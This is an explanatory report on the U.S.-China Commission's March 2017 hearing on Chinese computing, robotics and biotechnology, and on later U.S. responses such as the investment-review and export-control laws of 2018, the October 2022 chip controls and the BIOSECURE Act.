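# The U.S.-China Commission's hearing on China's pursuit of computing, robotics and biotechnology (March 2017)

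## The hearing, its date and its background

On 16 March 2017 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (the Commission) heard nine witnesses in Washington on China's progress in computing, robotics and biotechnology. Much of the technology they discussed was dual-use, meaning it had both civilian and military uses. The commissioners wanted to know what the Chinese government was doing to build up its own firms, how China compared with the United States, and what this meant for the American economy and military.

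The March 2017 hearing is separate from the Commission's hearing of 24 February 2023, which dealt with Chinese education and the workforce. The *2023 Report to Congress Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2023) lists seven hearings for that year, none of them on computing, robotics or biotechnology. The hearings immediately before and after the February one were *China's Military Diplomacy and Overseas Security Activities* (2023), on 26 January, and *China's Global Influence and Interference Activities* (2023), on 23 March. The closest in subject was *Hearing on China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies* (2023), on 13 April, which covered export controls (licences for sending sensitive goods abroad) and investment screening (government review of cross-border investment).

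Congress created the Commission in October 2000. It is a twelve-member body in the legislative branch, with a mandate to "monitor, investigate, and report to Congress" on what trade with China means for national security. The commissioners can recommend laws, funding or studies, but they cannot pass laws, write regulations or block sales, and Congress is free to ignore their recommendations.

The annual report carries that advice, and hearings are one of its main sources. Witnesses submit written testimony, speak for seven minutes each and then take questions. In April 2017 the Commission sent the record of the March hearing to the leaders of both chambers. In the cover letter, which opens *China's Pursuit of Next Frontier Tech* (2017), it promised a deeper treatment in the annual report that November. That treatment is *China's Pursuit of Dominance in Computing, Robotics, and Biotechnology*,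 a section of the 2017 report with two recommendations. It also draws on contracted research, published sources, and conversations with officials, academics and people in industry. The wording changed from "next frontier tech" in March to "dominance" in November, which is a reason to distinguish what witnesses said from what the Commission later wrote.

### The witnesses and the co-chairs

The agenda in the Commission's *Hearing on China's Pursuit of Next Frontier Tech* (2017) lists three panels of three witnesses each. The witnesses on computing were Addison Snell, chief executive of Intersect360 Research, which studies the supercomputer market; Mark Brinda, a partner at the consultancy Bain and Company, who spoke on cloud computing; and John Costello, an analyst at the risk intelligence firm Flashpoint, who spoke on quantum technology.

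The panel on industrial and military robotics included Henrik Christensen, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, and Jonathan Ray of Defense Group, Inc., a research contractor that had written a study of Chinese robotics for the Commission the year before. The third panelist, Patrick Sinko, a professor of pharmaceutics at Rutgers University, spoke about nanotechnology, which had no panel of its own. The biotechnology witnesses were Ben Shobert, founder of the healthcare consultancy Rubicon Strategy Group; Kenneth Oye, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology; and Edward You, a special agent in the biological countermeasures unit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation.

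Five of the nine witnesses worked for consultancies or private research firms, three for universities and one for the government. None came from a Chinese institution or from a company that makes supercomputers, robots or drugs.

Commissioners Katherine Tobin and Daniel Slane chaired and opened the hearing. Tobin said that China "is rapidly closing its technological gap". She noted that China had the world's two fastest supercomputers and said it was trying to repeat that success in biotechnology and robotics. Slane agreed that the gap was closing but said China's future dominance was "not a foregone conclusion". In a longer written statement, he added that the United States still had the world's leading experts and research in these fields and could stay ahead with the right support.

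### How a Chinese plan becomes a market

Everyone at the hearing took China's top-down industrial policy as given. As the Commission described it in November 2017, the State Council, China's cabinet, picks the industries it considers strategic and issues a national plan with targets for each. Ministries and local governments then write their own plans, with more detailed targets and planned support, and carry them out with a fairly standard set of tools.

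Chinese planners set localization targets, which are goals for domestic products' share of the Chinese market. For the state aircraft maker Comac, for example, they aimed at 5 percent of the domestic market for wide-bodied aircraft in 2020 and 10 percent in 2025. The state also provides subsidies, tax breaks, cheap loans and research grants, with local governments supplying the largest share of the financial aid. Procurement rules steer public purchases to domestic firms. In 2012, for instance, the central government told its agencies to buy only Chinese brands of car. Technical standards can also favor domestic firms. China's central bank announced an encryption standard for bank cards that was incompatible with the international ones, and Visa and MasterCard had to pay to redesign their cards.

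China changes its rules on foreign investment as domestic firms grow. Its planners classed foreign investment in the car industry as "encouraged" until 2010, "permitted" from 2011 to 2014 and "restricted" in 2015, once there were local firms to protect. Chinese firms also bought foreign ones, often with state backing, and the government recruited scientists abroad. The Commission counted industrial espionage among China's tools as well.

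China's support for its solar industry was a precedent that worried Americans. The finance ministry paid 50 to 60 percent of the production costs of selected solar firms, and state banks lent about $41 billion for new factories in under two years. By 2016 China made 71 percent of the world's solar modules. World prices had fallen by 80 percent between 2008 and 2013, and 86 firms, most of them American and European, went bankrupt or closed between 2009 and 2015. Chinese factories also produced far more than China could use, and the Commission listed this overcapacity, misallocated money and weak incentives to innovate among the policy's drawbacks. It saw the same risk in robotics, where subsidies had encouraged hundreds of new firms.

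Made in China 2025 was the plan behind most of the 2017 testimony. The Chinese government issued it in 2015 for ten sectors, including farm machinery, railways, robotics, information technology and biotechnology. An advisory body then produced a technical roadmap, the "Green Book", with more than 250 targets. The government calls the roadmap non-binding, but Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian (2025) note in *Made in China 2025* that a vice premier publicly endorsed it and most observers treat it as semi-official. These three members of the Commission's staff checked the targets when they fell due and found that China had broadly met them in about half the sectors. Of the three fields at the 2017 hearing, only biotechnology (as biopharmaceuticals and medical devices) was in that half. The staff members warned against treating the missed targets as failures, since some had been unrealistic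 from the start and China had still made large gains.

### The money, and the missing panel

The Commission counted at least $250.7 billion in state funds that the central government had announced since 2014 for strategic sectors, both to develop the industries at home and to acquire technology and expertise abroad. Chips accounted for $107.5 billion, listed under the National Integrated Circuit Fund. The next largest item was $44.8 billion from the China Development Bank, a state bank, to support Made in China 2025.

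These are announced amounts, not actual spending, and at least one item consists of credit lines, which firms have to repay. The chip figure is also hard to reconcile with later ones. Denis Simon, a professor of business at the University of North Carolina, told the Commission in February 2023 that the fund had started in 2014 with about $21 billion in state-backed financing and that a second round in 2019 added $35 billion (*China's Challenges and Capabilities in Educating and Training the Next Generation Workforce*, 2023). A third round in 2024 raised $47.5 billion, according to Blaugher and colleagues. The three rounds together total less than the Commission's entry for 2014, which probably includes provincial and other money as well as the national fund. Replacing that entry with Simon's figure for 2014 would bring the 2017 total nearer to $164 billion.

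The figure was still the right order of magnitude. Blaugher and colleagues estimated that central and provincial state-led investment in chips since 2014 had reached more than $150 billion by 2024, about three times what the United States set aside for chip production in its CHIPS and Science Act. China was still far from self-sufficient in 2020, when its producers met 16.6 percent of domestic demand for chips, against a goal of 50 percent.

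Semiconductors, the largest item in the count, had no panel at the 2017 hearing. The Commission had already covered them in its 2016 annual report, together with aircraft and cars, and the 2017 section refers readers to that analysis. The gap is awkward for anyone reading only the 2017 material, because supercomputers and AI both run on chips.

### The table of nine technologies

The Commission condensed its findings into a table of where the two countries stood in 2017.

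| United States leads | Close competition | China leads |
|---|---|---|
| Biotechnology | Artificial intelligence | Exascale computing (machines that do a billion billion calculations per second) |
| Nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) | Quantum information science (computing and communication based on the behaviour of single particles) | Commercial drones |
| Cloud computing (renting storage and processing on remote servers) | High-performance computing (very large or linked computers for heavy calculation) | |
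| Collaborative robots (robots that work alongside people) | | |

A note under the table lists the measures used: the number of firms, global market share, research funding, patent applications, articles in high-ranking journals, and citations per article. The Commission drew its evidence from the March hearing and its other research. It gave no scores or weights, so a reader cannot tell whether a technology is in the middle column because the two countries were level on every measure or because each led on half. Quantum technology looks like the latter, since the Commission described the United States as ahead in computing and China as ahead in communication.

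The table's entry for exascale computing compares forecasts. It lists China as leading because China's first machine was expected in 2020 and the American one in 2021. No exascale machine existed in 2017, and the world's fastest supercomputer ran at less than a tenth of that speed. The table also covers only China and the United States, so it omits Japan and Germany, which led in industrial robotics. Half of the second panel's title referred to industrial robotics, but the table's only robotics entry is for the narrower field of collaborative robots.

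The Commission described a problem with counting papers. Chinese researchers could earn as much as $165,000 for a paper in a top international journal, and in April 2017 the cancer journal *Tumor Biology* retracted 107 papers by Chinese researchers over fabricated peer reviews. Looking only at high-ranking journals and at citations partly corrects for this, but it does not address the larger question of whether an economy puts its inventions to use.

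### The hearing of February 2023

At the hearing of 24 February 2023, Robin Cleveland, who had been a commissioner in 2017 and now co-chaired with Reva Price, asked whether the Commission was "overstating the threat". The first panel dealt with schooling and economic growth, the second with universities and innovation, and the third with training for strategic industries. On the second panel, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2023) argued in *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies* that patents, papers and research budgets measure how well a country invents, but that long-run growth depends more on how widely its firms adopt inventions, wherever they come from. He sorted the indicators of the Global Innovation Index, an international ranking, into measures of invention and measures of adoption. China's average rank was 13.8 on invention,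 close to the American 11.9, but 47.2 on adoption, compared with 26.9 for the United States. Ding also found the word "innovation" 146 times in the Commission's 2022 report and "diffusion" twice.

The sorting was Ding's own, and someone else might draw the line elsewhere. Ding said the argument has less bearing on military power, which was half of the Commission's concern in 2017. To compare training for AI, Ding counted the universities with at least one researcher who had published at least one paper at a leading AI conference in 2020 or 2021. By this low standard, the United States had 159 and China had 29.

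Dahlia Peterson (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, described how fast China was trying to change that. Peterson, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counted 440 universities with a standard AI degree that the education ministry had introduced only in 2019, and more than 50 AI institutes and colleges. A Chinese ministry had estimated in 2020 that the country was short of more than five million AI workers, with one candidate for every ten openings. Peterson doubted the quality of some of the new degrees, because most of the 95 institutions that added one in 2022 were lower-tier, some of them rural vocational colleges, and the first students had yet to graduate. Her recommendations for American schools and hiring included teaching AI from secondary school on and setting standards for AI certificates.

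Simon described a similar problem in the chip industry, which was short of 200,000 to 300,000 skilled workers. Of about 210,000 people who graduated in chip-related subjects in 2020, fewer than 14 percent went into the industry. Many lacked the skills firms wanted, having learned from outdated textbooks, under teachers with little contact with industry, at universities that often had no pilot production line to practise on. Simon expected the shortage to last for some time. In the annual report section that followed, *China Educating and Training Its Next Generation Workforce* (2023), the Commission concluded that China's funding for AI and semiconductors could cause the United States trouble in the near term, but that weak schooling nationwide might hold China back in the long run.

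## Where witnesses saw the United States ahead: cloud computing, AI, nanotechnology and biotechnology

The witnesses on cloud computing and biotechnology mostly expected the American lead to last, for reasons that had little to do with research budgets. A government cannot easily make thousands of companies start paying for software, or quickly build a health system that rewards risky new drugs, the way it can order a supercomputer. Mark Brinda argued along these lines for cloud computing and Ben Shobert for biotechnology, though each also described how China might get around the obstacle.

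### Cloud computing

Brinda told the commission that China made up less than 2 percent of the world cloud market, while the United States accounted for more than half of demand. Aliyun, the cloud business of the Chinese internet company Alibaba, took in less than $1 billion a year. Amazon's cloud business took in $13 billion ($12 billion in Brinda's written statement), more than the whole Chinese market.

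He attributed the gap to differences between the two countries' customers. State-owned enterprises accounted for two-thirds of China's spending on information technology, and most of that came from government bodies, banks and telephone companies. In any country, such organizations are slow to move to the cloud because they run rigid old systems that they cannot risk breaking. In the United States, newer and smaller firms with little old equipment had moved first, and China had fewer such firms.

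Chinese companies also bought very little software, and piracy was common. In 2013 China spent 0.5 percent of its economic output on information technology, compared with 2.8 percent in the United States. Being a developing country does not explain the low spending, since Brazil spent 1.2 percent. Americans spent $5 on software for every dollar they spent on infrastructure, while the Chinese spent $1.25. American firms selling software by subscription were usually replacing software their customers already paid for, but Chinese firms had to persuade customers to start paying.

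Processors, infrastructure software and services produced more than 70 percent of the technology industry's profits, and Chinese firms were almost absent from all three. They did well at assembling plain servers to other companies' designs, but their margins were very thin.

Brinda used processors to show how hard this would be to change. The Chinese government had backed a home-grown design since 2006, and it worked in a record-breaking supercomputer, where engineers could write all the software for it. Ordinary business software is written for Intel's design, so Chinese clouds ran on Intel chips too. Brinda thought it would take more than a decade for those clouds to run entirely on Chinese parts.

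Aliyun's growth is the best evidence against him. Brinda said the company was growing by more than 150 percent a year, held over half the Chinese market and came close to Amazon and Microsoft on core services. Foreign rivals needed a license and a local partner with a majority stake. State firms told Bain that they preferred Aliyun unless they had an obvious need for a fuller foreign service. Such protection gives a local company time to grow large enough to survive foreign competition later. In its annual report that November, the Commission added that China barred foreign firms from providing cloud services to banks and some other industries, while Aliyun and its rival Tencent could open data centers freely in the United States.

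Aliyun benefited from protection, but it also succeeded because it offered Chinese startups a package of financing, online shops and marketing tools, tied to Alibaba's marketplace, that Amazon and Microsoft could not match in China.

Brinda cited analysts who expected Aliyun's revenue to reach $8 billion to $9 billion by 2020. They were about right, as Alibaba reported roughly $9 billion in cloud revenue for the year to March 2021. Amazon's cloud revenue was about $45 billion in 2020, so Aliyun had grown from less than a tenth of Amazon's size to about a fifth, mainly in China. The protected Chinese market made Aliyun a large company, but Aliyun has not threatened Amazon abroad or kept closing the gap in revenue. Alibaba reported about $16 billion in cloud revenue for the year to March 2025, and Amazon about $108 billion for 2024.

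Brinda was more worried about the cheap servers. American cloud companies bought them from Chinese and Taiwanese manufacturers and had no other large source. He expected the United States to suffer more than China if a trade war or a conflict over Taiwan cut the supply, and he wanted the government and the largest buyers to prepare a plan. He also urged federal agencies to use more cloud services. The CIA's contract with Amazon had reassured cautious companies that cloud services were good enough for them too.

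### Artificial intelligence

The hearing had no panel on AI. Addison Snell, the supercomputing analyst, treated it as the business of the large internet companies, and the biotechnology witnesses discussed it as a tool for reading genetic data. Eight months later, the Commission reported as a key finding that China, led by the search company Baidu, was "now on par with the United States" in AI.

The Commission's evidence was weaker than that. The United States still led in AI patent applications, number of AI firms and funding, and the Commission said only that China was "quickly closing this gap". It also quoted Kai-Fu Lee, a former Google and Microsoft executive who ran the venture capital firm Sinovation Ventures. Lee was optimistic about China's prospects but said that the most advanced research was still American and that Chinese researchers dominated the middle level. He put American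 firms two years ahead in driverless cars.

The exception was speech, where Baidu's DeepVoice system turned text into an almost human voice more than 400 times faster than the system from Google's DeepMind. This was a real engineering result, but the gain was in speed on one task. The Commission's comparison of public funding is also weak evidence of which country was ahead. It compared more than $7 billion that Chinese local governments had pledged, over no stated period, with the $1.1 billion that the American government had invested in unclassified AI research in 2015 alone. Both figures leave out the private money that Snell thought mattered most.

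Part of Baidu's strength also came from its two research laboratories in California. Andrew Ng, the former Stanford professor who had led its AI work, left the company in March 2017, months before the Commission published its finding.

It would have been fairer to say in 2017 that China was behind but gaining, and something similar was true in December 2026. The strongest public models then came from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best Chinese open-weight models (whose files anyone can download) were some months behind. According to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by Moonshot, a company that did not exist in 2017. The Commission was more accurate about the country than about the company. A lead of some months is also much less secure than the ten-year lead Brinda credited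 to American processors, because American developers have to stay ahead with every new model.

### Nanotechnology

Patrick Sinko said that China published a lot of nanotechnology research but sold few products based on it. The American government had put about $24 billion into nanotechnology since 2001, but its yearly funding had fallen from a peak of $1.9 billion in 2010 to about $1.4 billion. One Chinese funding agency had raised its spending from $90 million in 2004 to about $600 million in 2014. Sinko told the Commission that China had overtaken the United States in the number of nanotechnology papers in 2011. The Commission later put the United States ahead on publications, citing 22,067 American articles and 3,421 Chinese ones in the 20 leading journals between 2003 and 2013. Both can be right, since Sinko was counting all papers. Chinese inventors obtained only 4 percent of their patents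 abroad, compared with more than 57 percent for Americans. Most Chinese patent applications came from universities, while most American ones came from industry. Sinko attributed China's low sales to weak protection of intellectual property, cautious investors and a shortage of managers who understood both the science and the business. He mainly recommended restoring the American funding, because companies would not wait long enough for basic research to become profitable.

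### Biotechnology as a system

Shobert's case for American biotechnology resembled Brinda's for the cloud. New drugs take years to develop and often fail, so in his view an industry needs a combination of public money for basic science, regulators who allow for long development times, skilled people, close ties between universities and companies, venture capital, and a health system that pays enough to reward the risk. He said China had made progress on all of these but still had serious problems with regulation, university ties and payment. The country had gone more than seven years without updating its national list of medicines that insurance would help pay for. Much of its public support went into "digging holes and pouring concrete" for biotechnology parks, while the United States was paying for laboratory research.

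He also doubted that central planning suited the field. Drawing on the political scientist Joseph Wong's book *Betting on Biotech* (2011), he argued that Asian governments had done best in industries where others had already dealt with the technical uncertainty. Planners can fund ways to make a proven product more cheaply, but nobody knows in advance which drugs will work. Many of the molecules Chinese companies were developing were ones that foreign firms had passed over or regarded as imitations, and the evidence was of poor quality. According to reports in 2016, companies had withdrawn up to 80 percent of the clinical trial data they had submitted to the Chinese regulator. The regulator disputed a claim that the companies had faked data on that scale, but it admitted serious problems.

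Shobert did not think any of this made the American position safe. Venture capital funds for Chinese biotechnology had grown from $600 million in 2011 to $2.7 billion, and the regulator had improved greatly in three years. China's nearly 250 contract research firms did laboratory work for other companies for up to 80 percent less, and learned from it. The U.S. National Institutes of Health had lost 22 percent of its capacity to fund research between 2003 and 2015. Shobert wanted Congress to restore that capacity and speed up drug approvals.

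Kenneth Oye expected the American lead to shrink whatever Congress did, because the skills were spreading so fast. In iGEM, an international student competition in genetic engineering, the number of Chinese teams had grown from 30 to 60 in three years. He thought the spread of skills would also limit what China could do with a lead of its own, since a country cannot easily withhold a cure for cancer or a yeast strain that makes a drug when others will soon find a way to produce it.

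Oye thought Congress could easily damage the American advantage in talent. A high proportion of Chinese graduate students wanted to stay in the United States after their degrees, and Feng Zhang, one of the inventors of the gene-editing method CRISPR, had come from China as a child. Oye expected more graduates to go home as conditions in China improved, as had happened with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. He still advised against limiting student numbers or visas, because he thought the United States would lose far more than it protected.

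Oye worried less about safety risks from governments than from small groups, including well-meaning scientists who made mistakes. He cited researchers in Australia who were trying to control rodents and accidentally left mice with no immune protection against a virus. Reducing such risks requires common laboratory standards, so he wanted the United States to cooperate with China on safety while competing with it for the market.

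### Edward You's warning about genetic data

Edward You of the FBI thought American biosecurity policy had focused on germs and toxins and neglected data. He told the Commission that Chinese companies, with state support, had become some of the largest and cheapest providers of DNA sequencing. American hospitals and universities sent them tens of thousands of samples for research on cancer, diabetes and autism. The companies returned the results, but they had the data too.

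BGI, a genomics company in Shenzhen, fits this description, although You did not name it. The Commission recounted that in 2010 the China Development Bank gave BGI a $1.58 billion line of credit to buy 128 sequencing machines from the American firm Illumina. BGI became the world's largest sequencer and accounted for roughly a quarter of all DNA data sequenced in 2014. It also bought the American sequencing company Complete Genomics for about $120 million. Commissioner Michael Wessel recalled that the government had allowed that purchase even though some of these concerns had been raised, and he asked whether officials now took the risk more seriously. Without discussing the case, You said that reviewers at the time looked for unique technology and did not consider the data a buyer could collect later.

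The witnesses explained BGI's success differently. Oye credited large and well-directed public funding, while Shobert gave more weight to the company's engineering and to cheap skilled labor. The two accounts are compatible, since public funding could have paid for the machines while engineering and low wages kept down the cost of running them.

American law did not cover much of this data once it had left the country, according to You's testimony. The main health privacy law, HIPAA, restricts what American institutions can share without a patient's consent, but he said it might not apply to transfers abroad, and American agencies had no legal means of pursuing misuse there. Export controls did not cover genetic data. One Chinese laboratory had won American accreditation, and California was considering sending it patients' diagnostic tests.

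Hackers, some of them in groups based in China, had taken more data by breaking into American health companies, and the breaches affected tens of millions of people. Investigators had concentrated on identity fraud, but Edward You thought the diagnoses and treatment records were worth far more than the financial details.

Very little data flowed from China to the United States. China had tightened its cybersecurity law, and You said it was now almost impossible for data on a Chinese citizen to leave the country. Precision medicine, which fits treatment to a patient's genes and lifestyle, works by comparing one person with a very large population, so "whoever has the largest, most diverse data sets wins the day", he said. He concluded that with American data added to its own, China might come to dominate the drug market and leave Americans dependent on it for health care.

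The steps in You's argument about samples, law and access identified real gaps, although he gave no case of a Chinese company misusing American samples and called the combined dataset theoretical. His conclusion was a prediction, and the other two witnesses gave reasons to doubt it. Shobert said nobody yet knew whether computers could find useful treatments simply by working through the data, or whether that would take new science. He also said people did not trust Chinese diagnostic laboratories, whose prenatal tests had done very badly in recent studies. Oye described a Chinese applicant who was refused a state job because a genetic test showed he carried a recessive gene for a blood disorder. The man sued and lost, and lost again on appeal. Everyone Oye spoke to in China knew the story, and he thought people who expected such treatment would be wary of giving up their data.

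BGI's later record also suggests that size was not enough. By 2017 it had lost market share, largely to other Chinese firms, and had failed to market its own advanced sequencing machine.

Neither You nor Oye wanted to end scientific exchange. You asked for a government-wide assessment of the risks, and Oye wanted American researchers to have better access to American records, perhaps through a system like Finland's in which patients can opt out. He found it "a little bizarre" that stealing the data and analyzing it in China might be easier than using it in the United States.

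### Chinese drugs and American law since 2017

By 2024 the emphasis had moved from data to dependence on China. The Commission took up biotechnology again on 1 February 2024, at its hearing *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*. Wessel, who co-chaired the hearing, said that China's progress had strengthened its drug makers' place in the supply of lifesaving medicines, and that the United States might come to depend on China for the amino acids and vitamins in animal feed. Shobert had raised the issue of drug supply in 2017, when he estimated that more than 40 percent of the world's active drug ingredients came from China.

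The biotechnology witness in 2024 was Michelle Rozo, vice chair of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, an advisory body set up by Congress. In its 2025 report, *Charting the Future of Biotechnology*, the commission went much further than the 2017 witnesses. It warned that China was quickly moving toward dominance and asked Congress for at least $15 billion over five years, whereas Shobert had asked mainly for research funding to return to its 2003 level, adjusted for inflation.

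Chinese drug development has since advanced beyond what he described. In September 2024 the Chinese company Akeso presented a trial in which its lung cancer drug ivonescimab held the disease back for a median of 11.1 months, compared with 5.8 months for Keytruda, the American drug that was a standard treatment. The trial took place only in China, and delaying a cancer's growth does not prove that patients live longer. Large Western companies were still willing to pay for drugs that work in the same way. In May 2025 Pfizer agreed to pay the Chinese firm 3SBio $1.25 billion up front for one.

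Part of Shobert's argument still holds. Ivonescimab blocks two targets that researchers elsewhere had already identified, so Akeso improved on known biology. But he underestimated how valuable such improvements could be. Chinese patients and insurers paid little for new drugs, but that mattered less once foreign companies were buying the rights.

The BIOSECURE Act restricts federal business with Chinese biotechnology suppliers. The House of Representatives passed a version in September 2024 that named BGI, its former subsidiary MGI, Complete Genomics and two contract manufacturers, WuXi AppTec and WuXi Biologics. That version did not become law, but a revised one did in December 2025, as part of the annual defense act. The revised version names no companies. It requires the White House budget office to publish a list within a year, drawing partly on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military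 companies. Federal agencies may not buy biotechnology equipment or services from listed companies, or contract with firms that use them for federal work. The act also restricts grants and loans, and it allows existing contracts to continue for up to five years.

The act controls federal money, so a drug company can still use a listed supplier for its private business. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 comes closer to closing the gap you described. It bars Americans from giving Chinese companies access to genomic data on more than 100 people, or to samples that could yield such data, with exceptions that include some clinical research.

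## Export controls, investment limits or spending at home

The 2017 witnesses had a recent example of export controls to debate. In February 2015, the Commerce Department began requiring licenses for American technology going to four Chinese supercomputing institutions: the National University of Defense Technology and the national centers in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. The department believed that supercomputers built by the university were being used to simulate nuclear explosions. After that, Intel could no longer supply the processors for a planned upgrade of Tianhe-2 in Guangzhou, then the world's fastest supercomputer.

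### What the 2015 restrictions did

Addison Snell told the Commission that limits of this kind had been "counterproductive" because they immediately pushed China toward its own technology. In June 2016, sixteen months after the restrictions, China presented Sunway TaihuLight, which ran on Chinese processors and replaced Tianhe-2 as the world's fastest machine. Snell concluded that export controls could no longer stop Chinese supercomputing. They had worked when a supercomputer was a single product and Washington could tell Cray or IBM not to sell it. Since the 1990s, engineers had learned to build supercomputers by linking ordinary servers, so anyone with enough money and skill could assemble one from parts.

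Snell's evidence about TaihuLight, however, suggests that wider restrictions might have delayed the machine. Its builders bought networking chips from Mellanox, a company with headquarters in the United States and Israel, and Snell doubted that they could have built an efficient network without them, at least in the same time. The 2015 restrictions did not cover the center in Wuxi that housed TaihuLight, and the Commerce Department added the center only in 2021. Nor did the restrictions prompt China to start developing its own processor, since the government had backed that design since 2006. They may have brought the project more money and urgency, but Snell gave no figures to show this.

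Tianhe-2 is better evidence of the restrictions' effect. The Commission reported in November 2017 that they had kept China from upgrading the machine. The upgraded version appeared in the Top500 ranking of supercomputers in June 2018, about three years later than planned, with accelerator chips that the university had designed to replace the Intel chips that China could no longer buy. Its benchmark speed rose from 34 to 61 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second).

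Snell also mentioned T-Platforms, a Russian company that had dominated its home market until a temporary American ban set it back badly. The difference may be that China was already well into developing its own processor.

### What the witnesses proposed

Henrik Christensen thought the export rules covered the wrong things, because they listed components, such as better gyroscopes, while most progress in robotics came from combining components into systems. Collaborative robots had emerged within about 18 months, and the rules did not mention them. He wanted regulators to use the field's own forecasts to decide which systems to protect.

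He had limited faith in controls of any kind. "I don't believe in closing the fence and saying this is ours," he told the commissioners. He thought getting Americans to adopt the technology would be more effective. Chinese companies such as Baidu and the drone maker DJI already ran research laboratories in the United States, so Americans were getting the research while the products and profits went to Asia. He estimated that China invested $10 billion or more a year in robotics and the United States around $2 billion, but cautioned that many large companies do not publish their figures.

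Jonathan Ray agreed that better export controls would not be enough, because American and Chinese universities and companies had far more contact than the United States and the Soviet Union ever did. Some technology left illegally. In 2016 Amin Yu pleaded guilty to acting as an illegal agent after obtaining parts for underwater vehicles for people at Harbin Engineering University. Other knowledge left through academic exchanges and the Thousand Talents Program, which pays experts abroad to work in China. Chinese investors could also buy technology. Haiyin Capital had invested $1.2 million in Neurala, a Boston company that had won contracts from NASA and the U.S. Air Force for its AI drone software. Ray worried that the Chinese military might get the software and that American agencies might no longer be able to use it.

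He wanted such deals to get closer attention from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the group of government agencies that reviews foreign purchases on security grounds. At the time CFIUS could review only deals that gave a foreign buyer control of a company, so a small stake like Haiyin's could easily escape review. Its powers over foreign companies were also limited. When the Chinese appliance maker Midea bought the German robot maker KUKA, CFIUS reviewed the deal because KUKA had American operations. KUKA sold its American aerospace business to satisfy the security requirements, but Midea still acquired the rest of the company, including its industrial robots.

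Ray pointed out that CFIUS did not review American investment in China, and that the U.S. government had few ways to stop American companies from moving there if China offered them generous terms. He said that one American missile defense system had already needed new components because the old ones had become Chinese, which he blamed on IBM sharing its processor technology.

Brinda called for "a very high bar" on Chinese purchases of American cloud companies, however small, and for similar scrutiny of agreements to share intellectual property. He also wanted the United States to set barriers that would cost Chinese technology companies as much as China's barriers cost American ones. This would have been hard in cloud computing because, by his own account, Chinese providers had hardly any foreign business to lose.

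Patrick Sinko asked universities to watch the flow of materials, data and information to China. Commissioner Michael Wessel wondered whether the government should limit federal laboratory researchers' participation in the Thousand Talents Program and treat their knowledge somewhat like an export. Sinko shared the concern and took care to keep the Chinese students in his laboratory away from sensitive work, but he said nobody could prevent Chinese nationals from going home.

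Spending was also topical because the White House published its budget proposal on the day of the hearing. Carolyn Bartholomew, the Commission's chair, said the proposal would slash money for science and technology. Snell had heard that one Energy Department computing budget might return to its level of ten years earlier, and he called government investment critical for the largest machines. John Costello wanted steady funding for quantum research that was too far from a product to attract investors. But Brinda said budget cuts would do little harm to innovation in his own field, cloud computing, because private companies paid for it.

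### The 2017 report and the laws of 2018

The Commission made two recommendations in the technology section of its annual report in November 2017. It asked Congress to have the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body, identify where the United States was falling behind China, write a national plan and update it every two years. It also wanted the FBI and the Commerce Department's trade office to warn academics, businesses, startups and venture capitalists about Chinese investors and partners, recruitment programs and espionage. Although the section was about China's pursuit of "dominance", neither proposal would have changed the rules on exports or investment.

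Congress came closest to the first proposal in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which called for a national science and technology strategy every four years. The government went well beyond the outreach suggested in the second. In November 2018 the Justice Department started its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that also led to charges against academics over undisclosed Chinese ties. A judge acquitted one of them, Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee, in 2021, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2022. The department ended the initiative a month later, acknowledging that it had created a perception of bias. Kenneth Oye and Brinda had warned in 2017 that the United States could damage itself by driving away foreign talent.

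The Commission's *2017 Report to Congress* (2017), approved by all twelve members, made 26 recommendations, with the tougher ones in the chapter on Chinese investment. The Commission objected that Chinese companies with government money were buying semiconductor, robotics and AI firms around the world, while foreign companies could not do the same in China. It asked Congress to consider barring Chinese state-owned companies from acquiring American assets, and requiring a review whenever any other Chinese buyer took a controlling stake. It also wanted the definition of control to include joint ventures, venture capital funds and licensing agreements.

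In August 2018, Congress passed a narrower law, the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act, which did not bar state-owned buyers. It let CFIUS review some investments that did not give the investor control, if the American company had critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. A stake like Haiyin's in Neurala could now come under review. Senator John Cornyn had introduced the bill a week before the Commission's report came out, so the Commission cannot take credit for the law.

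Cornyn's first version would also have let CFIUS review American companies' transfers of technology to foreign joint ventures, which was close to what Ray had wanted. IBM and other companies objected, and Congress left such transfers to export controls. A companion law, the Export Control Reform Act, gave those controls a permanent legal basis and required the Commerce Department to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that needed protection.

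Congress had asked the Commerce Department to identify technologies that needed export controls, which should have answered Christensen's complaint about outdated rules. In November 2018 the department published a list of 14 candidate fields, including robotics, AI, quantum technology and biotechnology. Progress after that was slow. In *Unfinished Business*, Emma Rafaelof (2021) of the Commission's staff criticized the department for failing to identify the technologies.

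### Chip controls and the hearing of April 2023

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted a whole field at once, without waiting for such a list. The new rules applied to all of China, whereas the department's 2015 restrictions had named four buyers. They required licenses to send China the most powerful AI chips, the equipment for making advanced chips, and many of the parts for large supercomputers. They also restricted how American citizens and companies could help Chinese factories make advanced chips.

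Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, explained the reasoning that month in *Choking Off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022). The United States had tried to sell chips to Chinese companies while refusing them to the Chinese military. Allen thought this could not work because China deliberately mixed its civilian and military industries. The new controls relied on China's dependence on foreign AI chip designs, chip design software, chipmaking equipment and equipment components. A Chinese company that replaced one of these would still need the others. This put the United States in a stronger position than in 2015, when China had a substitute for Intel's processors and could still buy Mellanox's networking chips.

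It depended on other countries, however, because the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits on chips and Japanese companies make much of the other equipment. The Dutch and Japanese governments announced their own controls in March 2023, a few weeks before the Commission's 13 April hearing on export controls and investment screening. The witnesses included Allen, Sarah Kirchberger, Cordell Hull, Martijn Rasser and Emily Kilcrease.

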